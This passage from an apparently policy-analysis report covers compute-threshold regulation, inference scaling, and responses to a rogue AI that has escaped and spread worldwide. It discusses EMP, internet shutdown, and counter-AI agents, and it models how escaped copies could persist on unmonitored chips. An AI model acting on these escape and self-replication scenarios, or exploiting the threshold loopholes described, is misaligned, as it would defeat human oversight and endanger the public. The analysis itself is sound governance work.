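If ordinary removal failed, governments might consider measures that affect everybody. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice. The study assumes an AI that has spread or will soon spread around the world, can function without human maintenance, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. This is a far more extreme case than a network of hijacked television boxes that sends fraudulent messages.

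The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The effect on computers is highly uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and the large data centres that would be the main targets may be well shielded by their construction.

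The power grid would probably suffer more than the computers. Vermeer points out that the attack makes sense only if it harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to resist it, and an AI with backups or shielded machines might recover first. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. He concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a data centre or a region would be better when the target is known.

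Shutting down the internet would be an attempt to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating, but the network has few central points. Most of the largest operators that carry traffic between networks are probably outside the United States. The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, might be easier to switch off because twelve organisations, nine of them American, run its root. Most look-ups would then fail after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and carry on. Cutting the physical connections would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and traffic could still travel through private cables and satellites.

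The damage to everyone else would be severe, because finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of power and water networks all use the internet. Segerie had made the same objection in 2024, writing that a long shutdown would in practice mean starving the cities. A shutdown would also leave the existing copies where they were. In the growth model, a shutdown reduces b, perhaps to nearly zero, but it may also reduce r, since defenders would have to find and remove the copies without the internet. Any copies left when the internet came back could start spreading again.

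Vermeer considers specialised AI tools relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. One type would copy itself onto machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Clark similarly raises the possibility of releasing agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. The defenders' tools would have an advantage in hardware, because they could use whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for chips. But a tool under tight human control might be too constrained to win, and giving it enough independence to win might turn it into a second rogue AI. Both types would also have to enter other people's machines, which makes the Belfer Center's questions about authority much more serious.

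Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution once a dangerous AI has spread worldwide. This conclusion doesn't cover local measures, such as dividing networks into separate zones and cutting power to data centres, which he deliberately left out. Those measures could work well against a large model that needs data-centre chips, but they would do much less against a small one spread over millions of homes. The small model would also have the least computing power.

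He recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries beforehand, so that many governments could act locally at the same time. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) also calls for governments to improve the security of model weights, which would make some escapes less likely.

Governments would find it difficult to coordinate if nobody knew who was responsible. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US national security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind it. Until they knew, they could not be sure whether another government was a suspect or a fellow victim whose help they needed to remove the copies.

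## What limits on training runs restrict, and how well they track ability

A dangerous AI system that had already spread around the world would be very hard to remove, so many proposals aim to stop anyone from building one. Most do this by limiting training. These rules apply above a set amount of training FLOP, called a training threshold. Under current law, developers who cross a threshold have duties such as testing the model and reporting on it. Several proposals would instead ban any training run above the threshold.

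### Thresholds that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under the text as of July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*), regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities" and class it as a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes fine-tuning and the computation used to write synthetic training data in the total, along with the main training run. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), the developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattacks and collect information about serious incidents.

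A company can contest the classification by showing that its model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*). The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass that threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, with an evaluation unit of 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

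California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards it. The law requires developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and sets up a system for reporting serious incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill with the same threshold, questioning whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature warned that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too. A federal order from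 2023 also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 forbids a training run because of its size. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model, which took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would fall below both laws' compute thresholds. A model with 104 billion active parameters, the same number as Kimi K3, would cross the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 160 trillion.

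### Thresholds that would ban training

The main example of a ban is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their three thresholds are all lower than those in current law:

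| Rule | Training FLOP | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, new and existing models | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| MIRI draft, further training of a finished model | 10^23 | Ban |
| MIRI draft, any training run | 10^24 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties for the developer |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties for the developer |

The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training and falls under the limit of 10^23 FLOP. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the FLOP required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques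 on an approved list. The coalition could make exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, even those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft is still stricter than a limit on training alone, because it also restricts research into better training methods and requires monitoring of large groups of chips.

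A limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by current standards. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, and a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. A model with 32 billion active parameters could train on about 5 trillion tokens before reaching the limit, a third of what the hypothetical model used.

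Other proposals set the threshold for a ban much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a figure. MIRI's is the lowest, another is 10^25, and two are 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), one of the two at 10^27, would also cap how fast a model runs.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much training it would take to produce a superintelligence. MIRI's team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake. The team also favours a low limit because it expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and each year developers need only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of ability. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce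 a model as good as one that had needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

A mistake in the threshold matters more for a ban on training than for a rule that imposes duties on developers. If a model below the European threshold turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can still apply the duties to it. A ban has already failed once somebody trains a dangerous model below its threshold. A threshold set too low also does more harm under a ban, because it forbids useful models instead of only adding to their developers' paperwork.

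### Why regulators count training FLOP

Regulators would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. Companies can, however, estimate its training FLOP beforehand from the planned number of parameters and tokens. They also have to reserve the chips well in advance, which is why the AI Act expects them to know early whether a model will cross its compute threshold. They should notify the authorities within two weeks of finding out, according to the Act's *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

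Large runs are also hard to hide, because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. With 16 H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 730 days even at peak speed. At a more realistic 35% of peak, it would take almost six years, and finishing in 90 days would take about 370 chips. That many chips are much easier to hide than the roughly 100,000 that MIRI associates with a run of 10^26 FLOP, so MIRI's cautious limit is harder to enforce than a higher one would be.

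Large training runs are expensive, which helps keep the rules narrow. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a high threshold affects a few rich developers but not universities or small companies.

Training FLOP is a rough guide to a model's ability. A model's errors in predicting text generally fall smoothly as developers use more computation to train it. Its performance on practical tasks also improves, but less predictably. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Some researchers think such jumps are partly due to all-or-nothing scoring. The law-journal article recommends using a threshold to select models for closer examination, because training FLOP is not a precise measure of danger.

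Developers can also get more ability out of the training that counts toward a limit. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model, such as by distilling it into a smaller one, can cut the training needed to as little as about a tenth. A company might train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a smaller model distilled from it. Building a larger model from the weights of a smaller one saves another 20 to 76%. Regulators can respond to both practices by changing what they count. *Keep the Future Human*, for example, would add the training of the larger model to the total for the distilled one.

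### The assumption that training fixes ability

A training threshold works best if a model's abilities are settled by the time training ends. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes much of current AI governance as assuming a version of this, that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it.

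The assumption that training compute tracks ability was more plausible when chatbots answered straight away. That changed in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, the first model designed to reason at length. Inference scaling, which means using more compute to answer a question, might let a model trained below a threshold perform like one trained above it.

In a February 2025 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord described two ways inference scaling could undermine training thresholds. People could use more computing power each time they run a model, or developers could use inference to produce data for training a better model. The essay says the first could "derail" governance by training thresholds. Another version, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, uses the milder phrase "potentially undermine".

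### More computing power for each task

Ord offered a rule of thumb for the effect of extra inference, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and a user then gives it 10,000 times the normal amount of inference. Those four orders of magnitude of inference would be equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute (0.7 × 4), so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. It would match a model above every threshold in the table without another training run.

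This would be feasible for a few important tasks. If a normal answer takes 10,000 tokens, the enlarged one takes 100 million. A model with 32 billion active parameters would use about 6 × 10^18 FLOP to generate the enlarged answer, less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train it.

Ord saw a serious limitation in his argument, which was that most methods of inference scaling stopped helping at some point. He doubted that anyone could make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference with a model like GPT-4. But developers were quickly finding ways to use more inference. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computing power as the small model o1-mini on a set of visual puzzles, and its scores were still rising.

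### How much inference replaces training

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's arguments with public data during a fellowship at MIRI. He grouped models by their estimated training FLOP and compared the scores of the best ten in each group at different amounts of inference. His main comparison was of how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

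He concluded that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or roughly 25 times as much. This nearly matches Ord's rate, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is also about 1.4. However, the token counts he gives imply a smaller increase, of about 14 times. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score, while models trained with 10^25 needed 111,300.

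The computing power needed could be lower still, because a smaller model uses less arithmetic per token. If developers enlarge a model and its training data in the usual proportions, a model with a tenth of the training FLOP has about a third of the parameters. Twenty-five times as many tokens would then take about eight times as much arithmetic. Many developers depart from those proportions, so this correction is rough, but it suggests that the figure of 25 is more likely too high than too low.

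At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, the cost rises steeply with the gap in training. The table starts with an answer of 10,000 tokens and assumes that a model writes 50 tokens a second:

| Training FLOP saved | Extra inference needed | Length of the answer | Time if written in one sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 25 times | 250,000 tokens | 84 minutes |
| 100 times | 630 times | 6.3 million tokens | 35 hours |
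| 1,000 times | 16,000 times | 160 million tokens | 37 days |

A user could shorten the wait by running many attempts in parallel, but would still need the computing power. On the most favourable assumptions, the cluster that trained the hypothetical model could produce about 50 million normal answers a day, but only about 3,000 of the longest kind. That limit might be acceptable to someone with one important question, but probably not to a company that wanted better answers for all its customers.

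The last row may also be unattainable for most tasks. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period he examined. Models trained with more FLOP scored higher at any given amount of inference, so a weaker model could match a stronger one only by using more inference, and the stronger one stayed ahead if both used as much as they could.

How well extra inference substitutes for training depends on the task. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day. The larger took nine times as much training and scored higher on every test at every setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from each additional token. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more per token. Extra inference therefore seems to be a poorer substitute for training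 on harder tasks, which matter most for dangerous abilities, although a single pair of models can't establish this.

Pistillo and Villalobos had given similar rates in 2025. They estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, after which gains generally stopped. In mathematics and programming, they thought 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute could reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

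The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Both Ord and the paper by Pistillo and Villalobos relied on a 2023 Epoch AI analysis, which Villalobos co-wrote before reasoning models existed. Ruiloba Portilla's figure comes from newer data, but from only one test, and he had to use estimates of training FLOP because companies rarely publish it for their best models.

His finding that gains level off also doesn't cover cases where a model makes thousands of attempts and a checker picks the best, because he measured only the effect of longer answers. Pistillo and Villalobos' largest savings come from repeated attempts at tasks where a program can check the results automatically, such as writing code or proofs. For such tasks, inference scaling could improve performance much further than his data suggest.

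### Cheaper inference

Even an expensive substitute for training can quickly become affordable. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a fixed set of tests, with the cheapest model able to reach a given score. The median estimate was that this cost fell 73-fold each year. At that rate, an answer that takes 25 times as much inference as a normal one would, after nine months, cost what the normal answer cost at the start.

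The estimate of 73-fold a year is very uncertain. A weighted average across different scores gave 32,000-fold a year, almost entirely because of one series that started with the expensive o1. Without that series, the average was 27-fold a year, which would lengthen the nine months to about a year.

A ban on large training runs would probably slow the fall in inference prices. Prices fall partly because chips improve and partly because developers train smaller models that match older, larger ones. Chips would keep improving under a ban, but many of the new models would be illegal or need an inspector's approval. Laws such as the AI Act and SB 53 don't have this effect, since developers can keep training as long as they meet the laws' requirements.

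### Using inference to train a better model

In Ord's other scenario, developers use inference to improve the model's weights. They let a model reason for a long time, keep its best work and train a new version to produce work of that quality more directly. Then they repeat the process with the new version. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its network could suggest a good move immediately, and a search program could find a better one by running the network thousands of times. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search would choose, which improved both the network and the next round of search. After 72 hours, the program won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.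 After 40 days and 29 million games, the network played at roughly the level of a human professional without any search.

Every game of Go has a clear winner, which gave the program a reliable signal to learn from. Mathematics and programming offer a similar signal, but no automatic judge can reliably score essays or business plans. Ord thought it unclear whether the process would work for language models, and listed several ways it might stall, including the need for ever larger models.

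Reinforcement learning is a milder version of this process and is already routine. Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that developers were preparing to go further. Models have shrunk by almost half every 15 months relative to the size that would make training most efficient. This could be one such sign, because smaller models generate data more cheaply. But companies also want small models because they are cheaper to run for customers, so the trend is weak evidence that anyone is repeating the full cycle.

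The effect on thresholds depends on whether regulators count the computation used to write the data. Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and its developer trains it on the best 1%. Writing the tokens takes about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, while training on the selected 100 billion takes only 1.9 × 10^22. The project would stay well below MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP if regulators counted only the training, but would use more than six times the limit if they also counted the writing.

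The European rule counts the computation used to generate synthetic data. MIRI's draft defines training as computation that optimises parameters, which doesn't obviously include generating data beforehand. Inspectors would still see this project, because its training alone exceeds 10^22 FLOP and the developer would have to show them the data. A series of smaller runs would be harder to control. Limiting a model's total computation across all its rounds of training would work better than limiting each run.

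Ord worried more about secrecy. He argued that the AI Act requires oversight only when a company deploys a model, so a company could improve one internally for a long time without outsiders knowing. The requirement to notify the authorities within two weeks reduces this problem for models that reach 10^25 FLOP, but the authorities don't learn from the notice how quickly a model is improving, and models below the threshold aren't covered.

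Iterated training is easier to regulate than longer reasoning, because every round includes a training run. A user who gives an unchanged model more time to reason isn't training it, so a training threshold can't apply.

### Gains from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, list inference scaling among several improvements that change the main model's weights little or not at all. Some come from the software around a model. For example, Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Other improvements come from restricted information or equipment, such as a government's classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data gave the same improvement in performance as a thousandfold increase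 in pre-training.

They also give examples of small or cheap models catching up by using more compute at inference. With a method that repeatedly combines its own answers, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These individual benchmark results don't show that the weaker model had caught up overall.

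Critics could reply that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and most other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, so controlling the training of those models would have controlled the systems too. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, and want rules for companies, agents and cloud providers in addition to rules for models. They mainly reply that even if the best systems always need the best models, cheaper improvements let many more people reach a dangerous level of ability. This is a good argument for adding other rules, but a training threshold could still restrain the most capable systems.

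*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that developers can train a model below the threshold and use extra inference to reach frontier-level ability while avoiding closer scrutiny. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this for models that are somewhat behind, but not for models that are far behind on hard tasks.

The paper's point about testing also applies to models above the threshold. If a developer tests a model with a fixed amount of inference before release, the results may not show what it can do when a user allows much more, so the company could meet its legal duties and still miss a dangerous ability. Lawmakers who require testing therefore have to consider how much inference the tests use, and the paper recommends evaluations that take this into account.

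### How far inference scaling weakens a threshold

Inference scaling weakens training thresholds but does not make them useless. On many tasks, a model just below a threshold can probably match one trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute, if it is given enough compute at inference. In mathematics and programming, the multiple could be larger. Beyond that point, the evidence suggests that extra inference usually stops helping, while more training still produces better models.

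Regulators could allow for the leak by lowering the threshold. A hundredfold cut would move the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP, which Pistillo and Villalobos say hundreds of models had already passed by the end of 2024. The same cut would move MIRI's ban from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, the level MIRI chose for monitoring partly so that hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. A full correction would therefore remove much of the appeal of thresholds, which is that they single out a few large developers.

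Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting unusually heavy inference towards the threshold instead. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request, but its developer raises this to 10^15. They treat the increase as equivalent to 100 times as much training, which would bring the total to 10^26 FLOP and put the model above the European threshold. They call the increase three orders of magnitude when it is four, but the model would cross the threshold either way.

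Under such a rule, a model's status would depend on how people use it. The same weights could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and nobody could know in advance how much inference a later user would buy. Ord objected that the rule would regulate dangerous uses, whereas current thresholds regulate dangerous objects. He considered a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would be easier to apply, because the reinforcement learning that helps make long reasoning useful happens before release, but it would make the rules more complicated.

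Existing models are a bigger problem for a ban than models just below the threshold. MIRI's draft would let people keep using models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, many of which have already learned to reason at length. Its limit on post-training would restrict further training of these models, but users could still run them with more inference, better prompts and better software. The most capable system under the treaty would therefore probably be one of these older models, running with as much inference as its owner could afford.

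Scher and colleagues think their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. They want it to take effect before anybody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, because after that governments would have to control inference as well as training, which "would require more invasive measures".

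## The argument that available computing power undercuts a training-only limit

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" meant to prevent training runs above agreed thresholds. A training-only limit, the narrowest policy of this kind, does not restrict the chips that run finished models, so people remain free to run any model that already exists.

Five premises make up the case that such a limit fails against an escaped model:

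1. A dangerous model exists. Its developer trained it before the limit took effect, below the limit or in breach of it.
2. Running the model takes far less hardware than training it did.
3. Enough such hardware lies outside the limit's reach.
4. The model can get to that hardware, because it escapes, somebody steals it or its developer releases the weights.
5. Its copies can stay there and multiply.

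If all five are true, the training limit no longer restricts how much that model can do. A model counts as dangerous here if many copies running with nobody in charge could do serious harm, so it does not have to be a superintelligence.

All five premises have to be true of the same model. The first premise is frightening if the model is a secret frontier model, but the best evidence for the last two comes from small open-weight models that copied themselves between badly defended machines. It is easy to picture a different model at each step, which makes the argument seem stronger than it is.

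### Whether the limit could prevent the dangerous model

A supporter of training limits can reply that if governments set the limit early and low enough, nobody will train a dangerous model, so none can escape. But developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year.

Estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given performance is falling differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a roughly two- to sixfold fall a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compared estimates of training compute with models' scores on an index of ability and found a much faster fall, with a median estimate of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year was around 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2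 to 200.

The table shows how long it would take, at these rates, before a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues would ban training at 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in the training compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the 2024 study | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years |
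| 6-fold | High end of the 2024 study | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years |

The fastest rates probably overstate the problem for a limit imposed before anyone has trained a dangerous model. They measure how quickly developers catch up with a level of ability that somebody has already reached, and those developers can learn from the stronger model, for instance by distilling it. Under an early limit, they would have no such model to learn from. The fast rates are more relevant to a limit imposed after a dangerous model exists.

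*The Closing Window* (2026) says that this progress forces regulators to keep lowering the threshold for the clusters they monitor, and that in time a cluster too small to monitor will be enough to train a dangerous model. It says that rules based on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

That point is years away, and how many years depends on how fast the compute needed to train a given model falls. One H100 running at 35% of its peak speed does about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would need no more than that in a little over eight years. If it falls twentyfold each year, this would take about three years. These are extrapolations well beyond the data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*,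 which surveys the published estimates, advises against trusting the specific numbers even for the past.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold on its own, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. A steady decline would at least give regulators warning that their threshold was becoming too high, but a jump of that size might not.

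Some evidence suggests that a training limit would slow this progress too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If gains like these appear mainly in large runs, developers confined to small runs would benefit less. The evidence is partly extrapolated and concerns pre-training, so it may not hold for reinforcement learning. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that past rates of progress would continue unchanged under a ban.

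A developer might also break the rules. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed an agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. That would be 75,000 of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026. At 35% of peak speed, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 45 days, if the project could link them together without anyone noticing. The estimate assumes that inspectors are counting chips, so a project could presumably divert more under a limit with weaker monitoring.

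The first premise is most simply true if the model already exists. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, has completed simplified tests of self-replication from start to finish. A limit adopted tomorrow could not prevent models of that level. People can reasonably disagree about whether such a model is dangerous enough for the argument, and much of the dispute over training limits depends on this question. Someone who thinks models that dangerous are still several generations away has good reason to want a limit soon.

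### Whether it could run where the limit does not apply

Nobody seriously disputes that training a model takes more hardware than running it. Training the hypothetical trillion-parameter model takes more than a thousand chips for 90 days, while running one compressed copy takes seven. But seven data-centre chips are far more than most people own, and they usually sit in a server whose owner would notice if somebody else began using it. So the second premise is true for a frontier model, but it doesn't help an escaped copy much.

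Inference scaling makes the obstacle larger. Toby Ord pointed out in his Forethought essay on the subject that it lowers the value of stolen weights, because a thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the computation behind every answer. An escaped copy would have the same problem. For open models, both obstacles shrink over time because people keep releasing smaller models that do the same work.

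The third premise can be read legally or practically. Legally, a training-only limit doesn't cover running models, so any chip in the world can be used for that without breaching the limit. In practice, an escaped system can use only the chips it can buy, rent or take over. The argument depends on the practical reading, and most of the world's AI chips belong to companies that could shut an intruder out.

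In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of the existing chips, but a training-only limit gives nobody a mandate to look for chips that only run models. Even after such a search, the remaining 1.5% would be about 225,000 H100-equivalents at the January 2026 level, enough to hold about 32,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The escaped system would get only a fraction of these, because most would have owners with their own reasons to guard them.

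The strength of the case for the fourth premise depends heavily on how the weights reach other machines. An open release puts them on other people's machines without any escape, but no frontier model is publicly known to have taken its own weights from its developer. As for the fifth premise, copies persist only if they appear faster than defenders remove them, and no public experiment has measured how fast defenders can do that.

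For a small open-weight model, then, the last four premises are fairly plausible, but the model may not be dangerous enough to satisfy the first. For a closed frontier model, the doubts are whether it could be stolen or escape and whether enough servers could be found. This difference between open and closed models will not last indefinitely, because today's frontier abilities tend to reach open models within months.

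### What the limit still does

The conclusion is about one model. Even if it is correct, a training-only limit can still delay more capable models, and so affect which systems could escape and when.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a rough idea of how large the delay might be. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the paper's theoretical model, the growth rate of this horizon is proportional to the growth rate of the computing power used for training and experiments. If that computing power grew at half the rate, a horizon that would have doubled every six months would double every year instead. After three years, it would be 8 times its original length instead of 64 times.

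The paper acknowledges that its central assumption is contestable. The assumption rules out AI systems improving AI software so quickly that computing power hardly matters. A cap on single training runs also differs from slower growth in total computing power, because developers could use the spare chips for experiments. But the direction of the effect is fairly certain.

A training-only limit does little to stop copies of an AI that has already escaped. It gives nobody the power to remove them, and banning new training runs doesn't stop their weights from working. Each copy's ability still depends on how its developer trained it and how much computing power it has for inference, but the limit doesn't restrict the number of copies or the total work they do.

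A training-only limit might still hinder an escaped system that tried to train a successor. The system would ignore the law, but it would need a large group of tightly linked chips, which inspectors enforcing the limit would be watching. A limit with good monitoring could therefore help keep an escaped model at roughly its original level of capability. Critics of training limits tend to overlook this benefit, though it would shrink if algorithmic progress made useful training runs possible on a few scattered machines.

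### Three worlds after three years

The value of a training-only limit depends on what would happen otherwise. The table compares three policies three years after they begin, assuming that the world's stock of AI chips would double every year if nobody restricted it:

| | No limit | Training-only limit | Limit on training and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable model that might escape | Far beyond today's best | Today's best, or a better one trained within the limit or in secret | Much the same as under a training-only limit |
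| Stock of AI chips | 8 times today's | Up to 8 times today's | Close to today's if production stops |
| Chips that nobody monitors | Most of them | Most of those used for running models | Hidden chips, small groups and consumer devices |
| Effect of the policy after an escape | None | Might hinder the training of a successor | Also leaves fewer chips for copies |

The first row shows the main benefit of limiting training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Three more years of that growth would multiply it by 125. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, they would add a further factor of 27, giving the best new models the equivalent of about 3,400 times as much training as today's. A cap at today's level would leave only the factor of 27, or perhaps less if progress in algorithms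 depends on scale.

A lower cap would hold for longer. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, then after three years the largest run allowed under a 10^24 FLOP cap would be equivalent to one using 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, still well short of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today. If efficiency improved twentyfold a year, legal runs would overtake that model in about 18 months.

Limiting hardware as well as training partly addresses what happens after an escape. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a group that size could hold the trillion-parameter model at a full byte per parameter. The proposed cap is designed to prevent training, and it is strict for that purpose.

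Consumer devices are a larger gap. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether gaming cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and would not want governments to try. Puri found that ordinary uses such as transcribing customer calls, predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems took more computing power than any of the criminal campaigns in the study, so a limit low enough to stop the criminals would have stopped those businesses and laboratories first.

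So even the strictest of the three policies would allow a small model to run on scattered devices, though it would restrain a large model much more.

### How a growing stock of chips changes the numbers

The number of copies that an escaped model could run follows from three quantities:

copies = stock of chips × share reached ÷ chips per copy

A copy here means a full set of weights running on its own chips, and each copy can work on many tasks at once. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and each copy needs seven H100s. Suppose also that the model can reach 0.1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, though this share is purely an assumption. The model would then have the equivalent of 15,000 H100s, enough to run about 2,100 copies.

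If the stock of computing power doubles every year during a three-year limit on training, it grows eightfold. An identical model that escaped at the end of the limit could run about 17,000 copies, even if nobody had broken the limit or improved the model.

| What happens during the three years | Growth in copies | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The stock doubles every year | 8-fold | 17,000 |
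| The stock doubles every year, and each copy needs half as many chips | 16-fold | 34,000 |
| The stock doubles every year, and defenders halve the share reached every year | None | 2,100 |
| The stock doubles every six months | 64-fold | 137,000 |

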